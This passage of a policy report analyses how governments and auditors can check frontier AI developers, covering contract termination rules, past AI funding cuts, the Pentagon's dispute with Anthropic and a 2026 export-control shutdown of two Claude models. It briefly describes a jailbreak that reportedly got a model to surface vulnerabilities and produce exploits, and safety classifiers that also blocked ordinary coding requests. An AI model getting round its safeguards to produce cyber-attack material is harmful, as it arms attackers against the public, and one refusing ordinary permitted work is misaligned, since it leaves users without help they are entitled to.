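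A flexible duty to have working controls and let outsiders check them could stay useful for much longer than detailed technical rules. Directors may also be more willing than engineers or sales staff to delay a profitable launch. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

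Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), whose firm provides AI assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal (*Schellman CEO*). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules to protect careful firms from competitors that undercut them by doing less. Both critics would benefit from stricter requirements, but the problem they describe is real, because a company that can choose any auditor may prefer a cheap, undemanding one.

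An audit can be useful even when the audited company pays for it. American public companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law puts a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring them. A public oversight board registers and inspects the audit firms and can ban them from the work. Investors can read the auditor's opinion. The Accord gives independent directors a similar role, but it has no such oversight board and no published audit opinion.

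State laws can supply some of what is missing. Illinois has an audit law, and California has a registry of auditors. A law requiring audits can bind companies that never signed the Accord, and they can't drop the audit because a launch is running late. Lawmakers can also decide who receives the report and what happens if a company ignores it. Buyers and officials can use a registry to see who offers audits, though a registry doesn't by itself require anyone to undergo one. If the state can remove a firm from the registry for poor work, auditors have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on pleasing the client.

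The signatories expect that the government may eventually write their commitments into law. Until then, the FTC may be able to enforce them by arguing that a company that breaks its commitments deceives consumers, as it has long done with companies that broke public promises about privacy. It could try this argument against an AI company that announced an independent audit and never had one. A case would be much harder to bring if the company hired an undemanding auditor, received a bad report and kept it private, because the Accord allows all of that.

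## How governments end projects they pay for

US law gives agencies several ways to stop funding an AI project they are paying for, whereas an auditor who finds a serious problem in a project may have no power to stop the work.

| Method | Reason required | What the government pays | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not funding the next phase | Usually none | The agreed sum for milestones already met | Very little, since the recipient has no right to the next phase |
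| Stop-work order | None in the standard clause | Extra costs if the work resumes | A contract claim |
| Termination for convenience | The government's interest | Costs so far, a reasonable profit on them and winding-up costs | A contract claim, though courts rarely overturn the decision |
| Termination for default | The contractor's failure | The price of work it has accepted | A contract claim, which can turn the default into a termination for convenience |
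| Termination of a grant | A breach, or a change of priorities if the award's terms allow it | Costs the recipient properly committed to beforehand | An objection to the agency, then a lawsuit |
| Spending ban by a legislature | None | Depends on the wording of the ban | Only a constitutional challenge |

### What the US rules require

An agency attracts the least attention when it ends a project by letting a phase run out, as DARPA can with CLARA, because it doesn't have to show that the team failed.

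A stop-work order pauses a project while officials decide what to do. Under clause 52.242-15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contracting officer can make a contractor stop "all, or any part, of the work" for 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The officer must then cancel the order or terminate the work. Such an order would suit a safety scare because officials can halt an experiment before investigating.

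A contracting officer needs little justification to terminate a contract for convenience. Clause 52.249-2 lets the officer end a fixed-price contract if they decide that this is "in the Government's interest", and courts usually intervene only if the agency acted in bad faith or abused its discretion. To terminate for default under clause 52.249-8, the officer must show that the contractor delivered late, made too little progress or broke another term. Before terminating for either of the last two reasons, the officer must normally give the contractor ten days to fix the problem.

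Suppose a company has a $10 million fixed-price contract for an AI system and has spent $4 million without delivering anything. If the agency terminates for convenience, the company can recover the $4 million, a reasonable profit on that work and the cost of winding up, but not the profit it expected on the remaining work. If the agency terminates for default, the company gets nothing for the undelivered work. If a replacement then costs $12 million, the company may also owe the $2 million difference. An agency that suspects danger but can't prove fault therefore has a good reason to terminate for convenience, even though it has to pay the company.

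A contractor that objects must first file a claim with the contracting officer. It can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. Either body can award money but normally cannot order the agency to continue the project.

Grants follow different rules. Section 200.340 of the federal grant regulations lets an agency end an award if the recipient breaks the award's terms. An agency can also end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities" if the award's terms and the law allow it. In August 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make their discretionary grants terminable for convenience too. Recipients can object to the agency, but it is less clear which court they should go to next. That same month, in an emergency ruling on cancelled health research, the Supreme Court indicated that claims for grant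 money belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

Neither set of rules automatically covers the Pentagon's "other transactions" with AI companies, so an outsider has to read each agreement to learn how it can end.

Congress can end a project by forbidding agencies to spend money on it. It doesn't have to give a reason, and the project's staff have no agency to appeal to. The Constitution sets some limits. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on paying three named officials because Congress had used it to punish them without a trial.

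### Three AI programmes that lost their funding

By the mid-1960s, US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, much of it on translating Russian scientific papers. They then asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the work was worth continuing. Its committee, known as ALPAC, reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. It also found no shortage of human translators. The committee recommended further work on computational linguistics and on tools for translators, but agencies took the report mainly as a reason to stop. US funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for over a decade.

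Poor results ended that programme, but the research continued elsewhere. Peter Toma, who had worked on the American projects, founded Systran in 1968. The US Air Force was using his system by 1970, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. In Canada, a Montreal group built a system that began translating weather bulletins in 1977.

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who thought AI research had fallen far short of its promises. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the possibilities a program has to search multiply so fast that a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a real one. The council then cut its support for AI, and significant AI research continued at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex.

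The stated reason for the funding cut was disappointing results, and Lighthill's technical objection was serious. Politics within British science probably mattered too. The historian Jon Agar has argued that the council influenced the direction of Lighthill's supposedly independent review early on. Funding resumed in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, which the government started largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project.

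In 2002 DARPA began Total Information Awareness, a programme to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of personal records. Its director was John Poindexter, a former national security adviser notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra affair. Civil liberties groups and members of both parties feared mass surveillance of Americans. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, but in September 2003 Congress passed an act that barred it from receiving funds under that act or any other.

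Congress banned the programme because of political opposition over privacy, without finding that the software didn't work. The ban exempted counterterrorism tools for foreign intelligence, which were described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that major components had moved to a research office at the NSA under new code names. The ban had closed the programme's office and removed its name, but some of the research continued out of view of voters and most legislators.

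### A pause made for safety

None of those programmes ended because officials feared an accident. The best precedent for that comes from virology. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and some of it makes viruses more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start. On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments after several safety lapses at federal laboratories that year, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax.

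The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to spread between mammals through the air. Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses unless they expected the tests to have that effect. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted 21 projects stopped by the pause and later exempted ten of them.

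During the pause, the government commissioned a study of risks and benefits and got advice from an expert board. On 19 December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a new procedure. A panel from several disciplines would review proposals for research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the health department decided whether to fund them.

The pause worked well as a funding decision because officials defined the dangerous experiments narrowly, provided for emergencies and replaced the pause with a review. But NIH, which paid for the research, also decided which projects met the definition. In 2016 it accepted that experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which it funded through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, fell outside the pause. Critics still dispute that decision.

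The pause applied only to work that the US government paid for. The White House could only ask privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily, and foreign laboratories that had their own funding were free to continue. In 2013, for example, a team in Harbin combined bird flu with a human pandemic strain and produced viruses that spread through the air between guinea pigs. An American funding pause wouldn't have prevented that work. When Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025, he also asked for a strategy to control such research done without federal money.

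### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon came into conflict with Anthropic because the company wanted tighter limits than its customer did, whereas in the gain-of-function case the funder wanted tighter limits than the researchers.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models or block a forbidden use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While the prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

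In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

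Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Agencies began blocking Claude within hours, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company received the notice on 4 March. That morning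 Michael had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

The Pentagon could have ended its agreement and bought from someone else. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the Pentagon chose not to wind down the relationship in the ordinary way. The supply-chain laws let the government exclude a vendor from other contractors' work as well as the government's own. According to Lawfare, these laws had only one publicly reported use before this dispute.

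### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. An executive who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used a different part of the Act to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

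Hegseth demanded Claude on terms that Anthropic didn't offer, which went beyond asking for priority over other customers. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, although the department can direct otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can use it to force a developer to drop a safety restriction.

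### Each side's case

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the military should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier with its own red lines can veto their decisions. Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic barred weapons development and battlefield management. "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of commentary on the interview. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record.

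The Pentagon also claims that it can't trust the company. In a 2 March memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting to call for permission if they ever needed an exception to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use.

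Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better argument for the Pentagon. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company can criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about what they can do. This uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier.

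Anthropic replies that Claude isn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI can do with Americans' data. It says it never tried to interfere with a particular operation. It also has a strong answer to the sabotage claim, which is that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once it's running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary in court.

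### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two supply-chain laws have different routes of appeal.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the Trump and Hegseth orders and the designation under section 3252 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under section 4713 |
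| 27 August | San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and strikes down the section 3252 designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as an adversary. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also asked why Hegseth would threaten to declare a company essential to national security days before calling it a danger. But she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

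The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. After Lin's August ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

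In September, a majority of the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, whatever the company's motives, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The court accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" without reviewing each use of Claude. It also rejected the retaliation claim, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

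Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it meant something deceptive or subversive. She warned that otherwise the government could label any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked. Her reading seems better because, as the National Law Review points out, the majority's logic could cover an ordinary software company that can push out an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

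The two courts disagree about why the government acted, but the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower measure, the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own supply chain. A failed negotiation can explain that removal, but not why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor couldn't buy it for unrelated work.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026)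 expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. There is no sign that the court had ruled on the request by early December.

Until it does, the section 4713 designation stays in force. Contractors can't use Claude in work covered by the ban, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the designation as an active requirement. It is unclear whether the ban covers something like an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract, so some companies may stop using Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

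### Projects with other funders

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner had already switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Even so, Anthropic kept training and selling models. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on Nasdaq, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, about 400 times the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. Investors bought the shares while the Pentagon's exclusion was still in force, but Lin's injunction had already limited the damage, so the listing doesn't show how the company would have fared under the full ban.

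The government didn't entirely stop using Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. By April, NASA and the NSA had reportedly begun using Mythos.

Withdrawing government funding can end a project that depends on it, as many machine-translation researchers found in 1966, but a project with other funders can continue. To stop a privately funded model, a government needs legal power over the model or the company, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

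## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

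Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version. Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards and went only to selected partners, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains.

### From warning to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would launch Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials didn't object, a source close to the company told Axios. Two days after the launch, Amazon called senior officials to report that its researchers had got the model to give out restricted information about cyber-attacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the affair, quotes reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

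Around noon on Friday 12 June, officials asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company says he was on the phone within 75 minutes. In three calls with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Amodei argued that Amazon had found only a narrow weakness, and he asked for more time and information. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21pm.

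The two sides disagree about what happened in between. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic said officials never asked it to work with them, and just gave it 90 minutes to take the models down without describing the threat. Even if the White House version is right, less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the order.

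The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before letting foreign nationals anywhere use either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, and a wilful violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

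The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
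| 26 June | Commerce exempts some users of Mythos 5 | No customers | Listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | No customers | Listed US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public | Listed organisations, while Anthropic works to add more |

The exemption of 26 June covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For a few days, approved organisations could use Mythos, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since anyone had been able to sign up for Fable 5.

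Lutnick withdrew the controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

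Fable 5 came back with new classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block more cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers also caught some ordinary coding and debugging requests, which an older model handled instead. Anthropic promised to give the government access to future models and their safeguards before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Outsiders still don't know which of these changes persuaded officials to lift the order.

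### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that it will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

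The first provision is an odd basis for a worldwide ban because it is about countries such as Russia and China. Under the order, a Danish teacher planning lessons with Fable 5 would have needed a licence. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal analysis in Harvard Law Review, mainly objects that Lutnick restricted people from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

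The second provision isn't limited to particular countries, but the law sets a procedure for using it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they said section 4817(b)(2) required. Their letter contains 12 questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

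Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters, unlike ordinary licence decisions, don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true of letters under section 744.22, but it doesn't settle whether Lutnick could also use section 4817 without following that section's procedure.

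### When using a model counts as exporting it

Export controls usually cover something the recipient can take away, such as a machine, a blueprint or source code. A Fable 5 user only sends prompts to Anthropic's servers and receives answers, and the model's weights never leave those servers.

The Commerce Department had long treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export law, provided that the user received no controlled technology or source code. It published advisory opinions saying so in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website when it sent the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access from abroad, a change that would probably be unnecessary if the department already had this power.

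The department also had no rule on model weights to rely on. A regulation from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the regulation, partly on the grounds that it would hold back American innovation.

One of the two main defenses of the department's reading is that a user can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the department has previously said that potential access to technology isn't a release of it. Its rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

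The other defence is that some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised this possibility in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). This argument supports controlling those particular answers more than banning the whole model, but Lutnick's letter named the models.

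The regulations also exempt software that a company has already made widely available. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, Anthropic could argue that the exemption applied because it had already released the model to the public. If it doesn't, there was no export. The exemption argument wouldn't help with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public.

Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought Lutnick had drafted the letter so badly that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. But Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution to rely on that reading, so the letter could force a shutdown even if its legal basis was weak.

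### Anthropic's foreign staff

The order had firmer legal support where it covered Anthropic's own employees. When someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. If Mythos 5 is controlled technology, Anthropic makes a deemed export to Canada when a Canadian engineer opens the model's weights in San Francisco.

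Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign nationals under the rule, so an employee's access could depend more on their immigration status than on their job. Rozenshtein pointed out that the restriction could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Lutnick lifted the restriction for Mythos 5 after two weeks and for Fable 5 four days later.

Customers had a similar problem, because a company that builds a model into its internal software may not know which employees' requests reach the model. If a foreign employee in Chicago used a sales tool that sent requests to Fable 5, that could also have been a deemed export under the department's interpretation, even if the employee had never heard of Fable 5.

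### What prompted the order

The best-supported explanation for the order is a jailbreak, which both sides described publicly within days. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the administration acted after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood a possible jailbreak was the cause, but that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

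A later press report said instead that the order came because Anthropic had refused to give the government unfettered access to its models. No published document supports this, and neither Lutnick's letter nor Anthropic's statement gives that reason. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so any refusal must have concerned something more than ordinary testing. Anthropic's 30 June promise of pre-release access shows that access came up in the talks, but not that a dispute over it caused the order.

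Chinese access is a third possibility. Axios reported that the administration had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. The White House said it had learned that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use an earlier Mythos model. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak that Amazon found, though it was unclear why. Chinese access would fit the military-intelligence provision better than a jailbreak would. However, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

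The order's legal grounds and terms come from Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter doesn't mention cybersecurity, Amazon or a jailbreak, so it can't confirm any of these explanations.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. If that description was accurate, officials had good reason to hurry. A company that makes money from a model has a reason to play down its flaws, so it shouldn't be the only judge of how serious they are. *The Once and Future Fable 2* is scathing about the order but argues that Anthropic should have taken the models down while the two sides resolved their disagreement. It also warns that the company may be the one that is wrong next time.

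Anthropic responded that the jailbreak was trivial. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that Amazon's researchers also got Fable 5 to produce exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic said most of its other models could have done the same.

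Outsiders haven't been able to check these claims fully because the government hasn't published its evidence. More than 80 security experts and executives signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, the Miami Herald reported. They argued that the same problem existed in other leading models and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Many signatories use such models in their work, so they had a practical interest in getting Fable 5 back, but they also know what comparable models can do.

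Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier releases. The argument is persuasive if the jailbreak was as narrow as the company claims. UK AISI had jailbroken every system it tested, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would leave nothing on the market. Officials would need to show that this particular jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

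Anthropic said officials should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days before the letter arrived. He wanted outside experts to assess the risk, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### The fear of selective use

Many critics suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its fight with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

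Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, and that any future model crossing the same threshold would have to go through the government before release. That rule would be consistent if the threshold were public and applied to everyone. But Amazon's demonstration supports it only if Fable 5 did something weaker models couldn't, which Anthropic disputes. There is no public sign that OpenAI received a similar letter, though it had agreed to stage the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

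The available evidence doesn't prove retaliation. Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason to act, and they lifted the controls within three weeks, which suggests they weren't trying to destroy the company. Still, the secrecy makes it hard for the administration to show that it didn't retaliate. The four House members asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Publishing the results of such tests would be the simplest way to answer the charge of favouritism.

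### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than challenge the order in court, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported.

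Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It mainly argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Congress exempted decisions under that act from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger must show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some restrictions.

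Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion. No court decided whether the order was lawful. Federal judges can sometimes rule on a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could rule. The 18-day shutdown might have qualified.

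### A fast order with little review

The Commerce Department acted more quickly than a legislature could have, and its order affected far more people than cancelling a contract would have. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption, and Trump refused. Some European politicians called the order proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology their countries depended on.

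The order stopped access to the two models but not training. Lutnick required a licence to give foreign nationals access to them. He didn't tell Anthropic to delete the weights, stop improving the models or pause work on their successors, so its American staff could continue this work. An order like this one does almost nothing about the risk that a developer might lose control of a model during training.

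As an external check, the government had strong authority to act, but the steps before and after it acted were much weaker. Officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the warning that prompted the order came from Amazon. The government's testers had either missed the problem or seen similar weaknesses and thought them acceptable. Amazon may have had more people or better luck.

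It is also unclear who judged Amazon's evidence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said shortly after the shutdown that he had seen no sign that experts at CAISI or the NSA were involved. Kessler later testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a representative asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and cited CAISI. His testimony does not settle whether CAISI tested the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter or only during the negotiations afterwards.

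The government has not published a technical finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented serious attacks or removed a useful product for 18 days because of a misunderstanding. The government never had to hand over an administrative record for the June order, although it did in Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply-chain designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim".

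### Threats to use export controls again

Officials have since treated the order as a precedent. In his July testimony Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in Executive Order 14409. That path is supposed to be voluntary, but by his account developers who don't follow it risk a licence requirement under a different law.

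Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, went further and said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that didn't "cooperate", according to a Cato Institute commentary. The commentary warns that a president could use the same power to punish a company for its political views, because no statute sets a threshold for using it and the government needn't publish its reasons. It goes too far in claiming that a company therefore can't turn to the courts, since Anthropic could have sued, as Legion did. But a company that expects to get its product back in a few weeks by negotiating has little reason to spend months in court.

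Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from telling the government about their models. A developer that reports a jailbreak now has to consider that officials might respond with a ban.

The Commerce Department could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a control that applies to any model above stated technical limits. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing category for items the department hasn't yet classified. Developers could then see in advance whether a model was likely to need a licence. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

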